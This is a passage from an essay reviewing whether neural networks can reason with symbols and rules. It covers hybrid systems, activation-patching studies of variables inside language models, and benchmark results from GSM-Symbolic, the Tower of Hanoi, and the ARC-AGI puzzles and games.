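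Lampinen thinks the hybrid view gets intelligence "precisely backwards", The Decoder reports. He treats symbolic programs as tools that a reasoner learns to use. In his view, a Python interpreter is no more part of a model's reasoning than a calculator is part of a mathematician's.

A hospital that wants correct drug doses should judge the whole system, including any program it runs. But a score that depends on a program doesn't show whether the neural network itself can reason, because the program may have done the difficult part. Counting every model that runs code as a hybrid also makes the neurosymbolic view hard to refute, since nearly any success by a leading chatbot can then count in its favor.

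Advocates of symbolic machinery and connectionists can easily claim the same result as support for their views. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model wrote compact notes about positions, lengths and what each control did. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model explicitly built a symbolic description of the game, though he called its robustness the key open question. A connectionist could say that the model used notes just as Rumelhart's student used a page. Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains any special symbolic machinery.

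The other system, described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), has language-model agents write and test programs to solve visual puzzles. It scored 87.22 percent on one contest leaderboard. Running the programs shows which ones fit the examples, but a neural network wrote them all. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together, which doesn't clearly favor either side.

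### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Sutton thinks his bitter lesson still applies. He told the journalist Nicola Jones, whose article *Scientific American* republished from *Nature*, that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." The Olympiad results fit his view rather well, because a general language model overtook a specialized system within a year.

But Lean is a different kind of human contribution from MYCIN's rules about bacteria, because it mainly defines what counts as a valid step, and AlphaProof learned which steps to take. Sutton's objection applies to some of the system, since people wrote many of Lean's ready-made methods, and DeepMind added about 100 elementary theorems and several special tactics. It applies less to the search, which Sutton recommends. Stockfish, the best chess program, also combines a neural network with a search through explicit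 moves.

LeCun objects that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. There is a real technical difficulty, because gradient descent needs a slope to follow and a logical rule, which is either obeyed or broken, does not provide one.

One solution is to give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives "Socrates is a man" a value of 0.9 and "Socrates is mortal" a value of 0.7. A common formula sets the truth of "if Socrates is a man, then he is mortal" at 1 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.8. The error is 0.2, the shortfall from 1, and it changes gradually with both values. Gradient descent can reduce this error by raising the 0.7, but it can also lower the 0.9, so the network may satisfy the rule by giving "Socrates is a man" a lower value. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks trained this way may still break the rules, or learn something different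 from what their designers intended.

AlphaProof avoids the difficulty because its training only has to make the tactics from successful proofs more probable, which doesn't require a slope for Lean's verdict. It is therefore too strong to call networks and symbolic machinery incompatible, though the objection explains why engineers can't simply insert a logic engine into the middle of a network and train everything together.

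### A puzzle solver without a neural network

If symbolic machinery is valuable, it should be able to achieve something on its own. Case and Danger tested this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* by trying AlexNot, a program with no neural network, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

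AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. If the second grid in each example is a mirror image of the first, a program that lists all the colored squares would fit the examples, but the single instruction "mirror" fits them just as well, is much shorter, and also works on a new grid. AlexNot finds such programs by repeatedly altering its best candidates, guided by hand-written pattern detectors.

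AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the previous year's winning score as 24.03 percent. The gain is a little uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but it suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC missed.

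The 2026 winner reached 91.25 percent, so AlexNot is not competitive with the best systems. Its low cost is more impressive than its score. Case and Danger present it as showing that symbolic reasoning can contribute, and they say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

Like Meta-DENDRAL, AlexNot depends on its authors for basic concepts, such as movement and counting. AlphaProof has a similar limit. Hubert and colleagues note that Olympiad problems draw on a fixed library of mathematical concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. Joining a network to symbolic machinery makes it easier to use a concept reliably, but somebody or something still has to come up with the concept. Mao hopes that future hybrids will invent their own concepts.

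### Syllogisms as spheres

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, using statements such as "all X are Y" or "some X are not Y". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that networks can't master even syllogisms by learning from data. They propose instead a network that represents each term as a sphere and needs no training examples.

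For the argument "all men are mortal, all Greeks are men, therefore all Greeks are mortal", the network nests the spheres as the student nests circles, with Greeks inside men and men inside mortals. It then tests whether part of the Greek sphere can move outside the mortal one while the premises stay true. No arrangement allows this, so the argument is valid. If the second premise were "all Greeks are mortal" and the conclusion "all Greeks are men", the network could place the Greeks and the men side by side inside the mortal sphere, which is a counterexample.

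In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), the sphere network classified all 256 forms correctly, in spaces with 2 to 10,000 dimensions. It took an average of 64 seconds to confirm a valid argument and 11 seconds to find a counterexample. This is slow for a task ordinary logic programs handle easily, but the results show that exact deduction is possible with spheres and without training data.

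Dong and colleagues also gave the 256 forms to GPT-5, a language model, in four different wordings. Depending on the wording, it judged 98 to 100 percent of the forms correctly, but gave both a correct decision and a correct explanation for only 90 to 93 percent. When long random strings replaced the terms, it got all 256 decisions right but 25 explanations wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that more training can't fix this, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent. That is true only if training checks just the decisions, and developers could check the explanations too.

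They also argue that a language model can't give two valid next words a probability of 100 percent each, because the probabilities of the next token must add up to 100 percent. In traditional logic, for example, "all A are B, all B are C, therefore" can be followed by either "all A are C" or "some A are C". But these are probabilities of what comes next in the text, and a model can identify both conclusions as valid if someone asks about each in turn.

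Dong and colleagues' experiment with Euler Net is more convincing. This network learned syllogisms from pictures of circles and was 99.8 percent accurate on its original test. When they generated circles at random, accuracy fell to 56 percent. They repeatedly trained it on its own mistakes, and accuracy peaked at 97.8 percent. Even then, it could respond to a circle that wasn't in the picture.

The comparison with the sphere network is somewhat unfair. Euler Net has to recognize circles from pixels before it can reason about them, while the sphere network is given the exact relation between each pair of terms. MYCIN had the same advantage when a doctor typed in "rod". The study gives good evidence that high accuracy on familiar examples can hide serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show that all learning from data has the limit claimed in its title.

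### What the neurosymbolic view predicts

A good neurosymbolic system will probably make most of its mistakes when it translates language or pictures into symbols, because the deduction after that is exact. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat asked an early language model to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked right at first but implied that the date was touching the object. A logic engine would have made valid deductions from this mistranslation.

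The view also predicts that networks will keep benefiting from explicit machinery as they improve. Critics who think AI lacks concepts have less reason to expect this, since a logic engine doesn't supply the missing concepts. Connectionists accept that tools help, but they expect a better-trained network to solve longer and less familiar problems without them.

The Tower of Hanoi could test these predictions, because its rules stay the same while the solution grows. Three disks take at least 7 moves, four take 15 and ten take 1,023, yet a short program can solve any size. If the neurosymbolic view is right, then even with much more training, every network working alone should start to fail at some size that a hybrid can still solve. If the connectionists are right, that size should keep rising, and people working without paper should fail at much smaller sizes. The experimenters would have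 to decide beforehand whether the network may run code, since both sides would count a model that wrote the program itself as evidence for their view.

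## Whether networks form variables and rules inside themselves

A puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi can show how far a network gets, but not how it produces its moves. To study that, researchers can examine the calculations inside the network, and the three positions lead to different expectations about what they will find.

Marcus thinks that language models have no explicit variables. If he is right, a model's handling of a word should depend on what it has learned about that word and similar ones, and nothing inside the model should stay the same when an unrelated word replaces it. Connectionists expect training to produce something like a variable wherever it helps with a task, though probably an approximate one that its content can interfere with. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems can accept that networks learn some variables, but they doubt that networks apply rules reliably, so they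 expect partial rules that fail in places. Marcus's expectation is the easiest to refute, because a single clear case of a learned variable would count against it.

### Swapping activations between two runs

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs. Its activations, the numbers that its units compute and pass on, change with every input. An activation can contain information that the network never uses, so researchers often change activations to find out which ones affect the output. The standard method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two prompts:

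1. The researcher gives a model the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. She gives it "The Colosseum is in", and it continues with "Rome".
3. She runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the one she saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now favors "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If it still outputs "Rome", the information was somewhere else. The researcher can map where the information is by repeating the swap at every layer and position.

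### A pattern that works for any token

Yang et al. used activation patching to look for variables. Each of their prompts contains two complete triplets of random tokens and an unfinished one. In one example, the complete triplets are "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the unfinished one is "ks ixe". These triplets follow the pattern ABA, so the missing token is "ks". Other prompts follow the pattern ABB, in which the last token repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, completed the third triplet correctly 95 percent of the time. Because the tokens are random, the model could not have learned from its training data which ones go together.

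The task comes from an experiment in which Marcus and his colleagues played syllables such as "ga na ga" to seven-month-old infants. Two later studies did not replicate its result. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants and the original recordings, and the infants looked equally long whether or not the new syllables fitted the pattern. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect.

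The 1999 result is now poor evidence that people start life with variables, although dozens of other studies had reported the effect in some form, and an infant may notice a pattern without looking longer at anything. The replications don't affect the use of the task with language models, where it tests what the model does with tokens it has never seen together.

Yang et al. found that the model solves the task in three stages. Each depends on a different group of attention heads:

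1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the tokens within each triplet. In "iac ilege iac", the last token matches the first. The heads pass on mainly the position of the match rather than the token itself, which marks the last token as another A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt, where the missing token belongs. They draw on the last item of each complete triplet, which was A both times, and predict another A.
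3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the token that fills the role of A in the unfinished triplet and produce "ks".

In the last stage, A works much like x in the argument about Socrates. It refers to whatever fills a certain role, and the model looks up the filler only when needed.

### Telling a variable from its filler

An activation that leads to the answer "ks" might stand for the role A, or it might just stand for "ks". To separate these possibilities, Yang et al. paired the original prompt with two others:

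| Prompt | Triplets | Pattern | Missing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| New pattern, same answer | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| Same pattern, new answer | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

Suppose a researcher copies an activation from the second prompt into the original. If the activation stands for the token "ks", the model's answer should not change, because "ks" completes both prompts. If it stands for the role B, the model should repeat the second item of the original's unfinished triplet and answer "ixe".

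Copying an activation from the third prompt reverses the predictions. An activation that stands for the role A should leave the answer unchanged, because both prompts follow ABA, while one that stands for a token should change the answer to "ixe".

The results of the swaps fitted the three stages. Activations from the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "ixe" when they came from the prompt with the new pattern, so they carried roles. Activations from later layers had this effect when they came from the prompt with the new answer, so they carried tokens.

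Yang et al. also switched heads off, starting with those that had mattered most in the swaps. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

However, the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contain some information about which tokens are present. Yang et al. therefore trained a simple program to tell ABA from ABB using these outputs, then tested it on prompts with completely different tokens. It was more than 98 percent accurate, so part of each output represents the pattern in the same way whatever the tokens are. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the model more likely carries out the three stages approximately than exactly. They suggested that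 the remaining information about tokens might explain why content affects language models' reasoning.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the model already has this machinery and does not build it from the examples in the prompt. With one example, the models she studied were right 17 percent of the time. When she copied in activations from prompts with ten examples, accuracy rose to 88 percent. With no examples, the same method raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent.

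Wessel could also swap the output of the symbolic induction heads between prompts that shared no tokens. In another experiment, she gave the model no examples and instead inserted a vector representing the pattern. Accuracy rose to 86 percent, but fell to 13 percent when she switched off the retrieval heads. This would be expected if the vector specifies which role to fill and the retrieval heads find the filler. The model therefore seems to learn how to follow patterns in training and to use the examples to identify which one to follow.

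These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models have no variables. But the rule is very simple, since it requires only recognizing that two tokens are the same.

### Adding numbers on a circle

A much smaller network learned a harder rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is the wrap-around arithmetic that Lampinen and McClelland taught to adults, but with numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums.

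The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't trained on, as one would expect from memorization. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. If 113 equal steps make a full turn, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle of 37. Sums start again from 0 after 112 because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

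The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

Here w is the size of one step. For 100 and 50, the right-hand side is 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 = −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer c by calculating cos w(a + b − c), which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise. With such small steps, though, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. The network avoids near ties by combining scores from five larger step sizes, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the small step. If the five scores count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 38 gets about −2.

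Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than guessing when they removed these five step sizes from its calculations, but slightly better than the intact network when they removed everything else instead. The network therefore uses the formula, which is not just a pattern that someone can read into its weights.

Nobody gave the network any trigonometry, but its training favored a compact solution because it included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Memorizing thousands of sums takes larger weights than the circular method does. The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Weight decay removed the memorized answers only after that. Without weight decay or similar pressure, the networks never found the general rule.

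The circular method covers every pair of the 113 numbers, but each number has its own token, and the network had to learn that token's angle from sums that included it. If a number had never appeared in training, nothing would have led the network to place it correctly on the circle. Marcus's network failed on odd numbers for much the same reason. The circular method is therefore limited to a fixed list of items. The ABA mechanism works for almost any token in the vocabulary, but its rule is much simpler.

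Other networks have learned similar solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn quite different mechanisms for the same task.

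### Subtraction with a bag of heuristics

Nanda's network was trained only on addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how general language models do arithmetic and found no comparable method. They studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, using short problems such as 226 − 68.

Nikankin and colleagues swapped the activations of individual units and found that about 200 units in each middle and late layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even.

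Several units together can find an answer that no single unit can. In a simplified example, one unit favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third narrows these to 158, the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 percent of the most important units to a recognizable pattern. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, and it usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't collapse because every problem fits several patterns, and the units for the others still worked.

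The method also makes mistakes that proper subtraction would not. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail when too few units matched a problem, but the problems it got wrong had more matching units on average. Those units did not raise the score of the right answer enough. This kind of inconsistent rule-following makes advocates of neurosymbolic systems want models to use a calculator.

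There are two reasons not to conclude that language models can't learn to subtract properly. Llama3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that column subtraction requires. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with one token per digit might work differently. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write out the columns and borrow from the tens.

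The two arithmetic studies are compatible. Nanda's network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, in a way that steadily favored a compact solution. For a language model, arithmetic is a tiny part of what it has to predict, and a rough rule about ranges reduces its error immediately. Nikankin and colleagues followed one of their models through training and found that the earliest version that was good at arithmetic already used the heuristics. They saw no sign that a general method replaced these later.

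### Larger models and harder tasks

The three-stage mechanism appears in several models. Yang et al. tested 13 models from four families, the largest with 72 billion weights. Given ten examples, every model except the GPT-2 models was nearly perfect at the ABA and ABB patterns, and the successful models all had the three groups of heads in the same order. The GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion weights, did poorly and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. Variables may therefore appear only when a model or its training data is large enough, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

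Yang et al. found the same three stages in two harder tasks. One used letter strings, with relations such as "the next letter in the alphabet", and the other used pairs of words with the same or opposite meanings. The letter strings often relied on the same heads as ABA, but the word pairs relied on largely different ones, and even the heads for synonyms and antonyms overlapped little. This suggests that the model has several specialized mechanisms that follow the same three stages, rather than one general mechanism for handling variables.

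*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points in a similar direction. The researchers gave models mathematical and symbolic problems that followed the same rules in vocabularies with no words in common. The models' activations were most alike across vocabularies in the middle layers, where Yang et al. had found the symbolic induction heads. Similarity is weaker evidence than a successful swap, because a model may not use everything it represents.

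*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides a stricter test. The researchers built activations by multiplying separate vectors for roles and fillers, following Smolensky's method, instead of copying activations from another prompt. In a model with 13 billion weights, the artificial activations had nearly the same effect as real ones. Training therefore seems to have produced something close to what Smolensky designed by hand.

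Researchers still know most about small models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn from a few examples to label sentences "foo" or "bar". Even in these models, some functions depend on a few heads that the researchers could name, while others are spread over so many that the researchers could only describe the group as a whole. Outside researchers can do this work only on models whose weights are public. The companies with the strongest models keep theirs private, so nobody outside those companies can check whether the models that prove new theorems use anything like the three stages.

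### What a successful swap proves

Activation patching can mislead even on a small model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, warns that a successful swap does not prove the activation is the only cause of a behavior. A failed swap does not prove the activation is irrelevant, because another part of the network may do the same job. The swapped activation may also carry several pieces of information at once, or put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Switching heads off and testing new tokens, as Yang et al. did, reduces these risks but does not eliminate them.

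Researchers also have to decide in advance which prompts to compare and what to measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work showing that these choices can change the results substantially. It treats a successful swap as evidence about one experimental setup rather than a complete explanation of how the model works.

A larger problem is that a model may have a variable for a role and still base its answer on the particular word that fills it. Yang et al. chose random tokens so that only the pattern could help. Ordinary questions also contain familiar words, which can themselves suggest an answer, as in Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about coffee and stew.

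In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that evidence for a new ability is most convincing when researchers find a compact internal mechanism behind it and can change the behavior by intervening on that mechanism. They note that researchers have never tested most of the 137 abilities in a well-known catalogue this way.

The experiments also barely address Constantin's question about concepts, because a model could bind variables perfectly without having good concepts to assign to them. In the ABA task, the two "iac" tokens are the same item in the model's vocabulary, so the model doesn't have to work out that they belong together. It would have to do so to recognize a photograph and a sketch as the same man.

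### Whether a learned variable is a symbol

Both sides of the old debate can cite these findings in their support. Yang et al. think their results contradict the view, which they attribute to Marcus and others, that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to reason abstractly. They also think the results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks apparently learned to reason abstractly only by developing a form of symbol processing. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites the three-stage mechanism as a reason to pursue neurosymbolic systems.

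Whether transformers form variables by themselves depends largely on what counts as built in. They have no ready-made variables, but Yang et al. point out that attention has two useful features. It compares tokens with one another, which makes repetitions easy to detect, and it separates the information used to find a token from the information it retrieves, which makes fillers easy to look up. Every token also has its own place in the network, so a role can attach to one token without affecting the others. A nativist could fairly say that engineers built in half of the mechanism. But they designed it for translating sentences, and it is far more general than a rule about ABA.

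The connectionists therefore have the better case about where variables come from, since training on text produced them and no engineer specified what A should mean. The symbolic tradition was right that a system needs some way to separate roles from fillers. Smolensky and other connectionists had long accepted this, so the finding counts more against those who believed that resemblance between words would be enough.

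The remaining disagreement is about how exact the variables are. A network that implemented a symbol system would treat every filler alike. The heads Yang et al. identified keep traces of particular tokens, which suggests that language models don't quite do this. If those traces cause mistakes, a description in terms of A and B will predict what the model usually does, but researchers will need the vectors to predict its mistakes. Yang et al. leave this open, along with whether human brains use similar approximate variables.

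## Whether models apply a rule reliably in unfamiliar cases

Outside researchers can't look inside the strongest models, but they can test how those models behave. They usually take a problem that a model solves, change the names, numbers or wording but not the rule, and see whether the model still solves it. A teacher could similarly ask a student who has correctly subtracted 68 from 226 to subtract 69 from 237, to check whether the student can borrow from the tens or has only memorized the first answer.

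A drop in accuracy is good evidence that a model lacks a rule only if the new problem is no harder than the old one, the drop is too large to be chance, and the model had enough room and information to answer. Three famous tests from 2023 to 2025 seemed to show that models lacked rules, but each had a problem with one of these conditions.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who had composed Abyssal Melodies, the models almost never gave the right name. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real families, naming a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33 percent of the time.

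To a person, both questions are about the same fact. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, still cite the curse as a sign that models learn associations rather than logical relations. But Berglund and colleagues had themselves noted that a model easily reverses a statement that appears in its prompt. The model can therefore apply the rule that if A is B, then B is A, but it has trouble finding the fact. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability of the words that follow his name, but does not raise the probability of his name when the title comes first. People have a milder form of this trouble when reciting the alphabet backwards. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse order.

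### GSM-Symbolic

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 word problems from a popular test of school mathematics into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point, and some small models' scores fell by several.

A second change, adding an irrelevant remark to the problems, had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

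Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the drops in accuracy with new names and numbers could be due to chance, and that the new numbers tended to be larger, making the arithmetic harder. The result with the kiwis is harder to dismiss, although a child might also assume that a teacher mentions small kiwis for a reason. A year later, language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. They could hardly have done so by recalling old solutions and changing the numbers, but irrelevant remarks might still mislead them.

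### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another Apple group, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, kept the rule the same and made the problem longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well on small towers but failed completely on large ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved a tower of ten disks. Putting the full method in the prompt hardly helped. Past a certain puzzle size, the models wrote less reasoning than they did for easier puzzles.

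Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of a Claude model. He later described it as partly a joke, but it correctly pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail. It also argued that listing every move for a large tower can exceed the length limit on a model's answer, whereas a short program that prints the moves fits easily. The length limit explains less, because Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still went wrong at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves. They also found that models could solve river crossings with over a hundred pairs of travelers, as long as a solution existed.

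Even a model that knows the rule can fail suddenly as the puzzle gets longer. Suppose it makes 99.5 percent of its moves correctly and can't take any back. It would complete the 127 moves for a tower of seven disks 53 percent of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks 0.6 percent of the time. In late 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant built a system to keep such errors from accumulating. They gave a small OpenAI model the method, asked it for one move at a time, and accepted a move only when it was far enough ahead in a vote among repeated answers. The system solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The model had to be able to apply the rule for this to work, but the researchers supplied both the method and the voting.

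### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

All of these tests used familiar kinds of problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at familiar problems is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce such skill with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this definition, someone who learns to play decent chess in a weekend may be more intelligent than a program that needed millions of games, even if the program always wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

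Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure this. They assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and every puzzle has its own rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, describe a simple puzzle in this style. The first grid in each example contains a hollow yellow rectangle and some red squares. In the second grid, some of the red squares are green. A solver might reason as follows:

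1. The rectangle hasn't changed, and neither has the position of anything else. Only colors have changed.
2. Some red squares turned green and others didn't, so the rule must pick out certain squares.
3. In the first example, the green squares are all near the middle of the grid. They are also all inside the rectangle.
4. In the second example, the rectangle is in a corner, and the squares inside it still turn green. The middle of the grid is therefore irrelevant.
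5. The rule is to turn red squares green if they are inside the rectangle, so the solver does this in the new grid.

An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a solver whose rule was only "near the middle" would get some new grids right by luck and others wrong.

Language models' scores on these puzzles rose from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC puzzles, but not on the ones in the test.

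In 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the earlier contest had shown that progress required more than scaling up the deep learning methods that had prevailed until then. The new puzzles often combine several rules. The scores for late 2025 below come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and those for 2026 from ARC Prize's *Results*:

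| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Large commercial models are harder to enter in the annual contest because systems must run on limited hardware without internet access. Even so, Faisal reports that in 2026 four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize.

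These scores show that language models can do more than repeat rules from their training data. They are weaker evidence that models can solve truly unfamiliar problems, because developers have known the format since 2019 and can train their models on any number of similar puzzles. Each puzzle therefore tests a new rule within a familiar kind of task. Lake and Baroni's success with invented grammars had the same limitation.

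### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, introduced a different kind of task, in which a model plays simple turn-based games without knowing the rules or the goal and must discover both by trying things out. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

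By November the best score was 100 percent, but it came from a different setup than the early scores. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls a "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had raised the issue of the test setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn, because the official setup discarded its reasoning after each action. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it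 wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

In September ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of score:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |
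| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* give the standard scores for the two November models. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 percent without naming the setup, which was evidently the adapted one.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard setup at maximum effort. Memory therefore mattered more than extra thinking. The adapted score is the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule, because the standard setup erases the model's train of thought after every move, which nobody would do when testing a person. The standard score measures how well the model can record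 what it has learned in notes.

Models have improved greatly in both setups since March. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Smaller systems can also do well when they test their guesses. Frieder's agents, which run on an open model, scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. They did this by trying short series of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses.

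But the games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be artificial general intelligence.

### Ten tests for every puzzle

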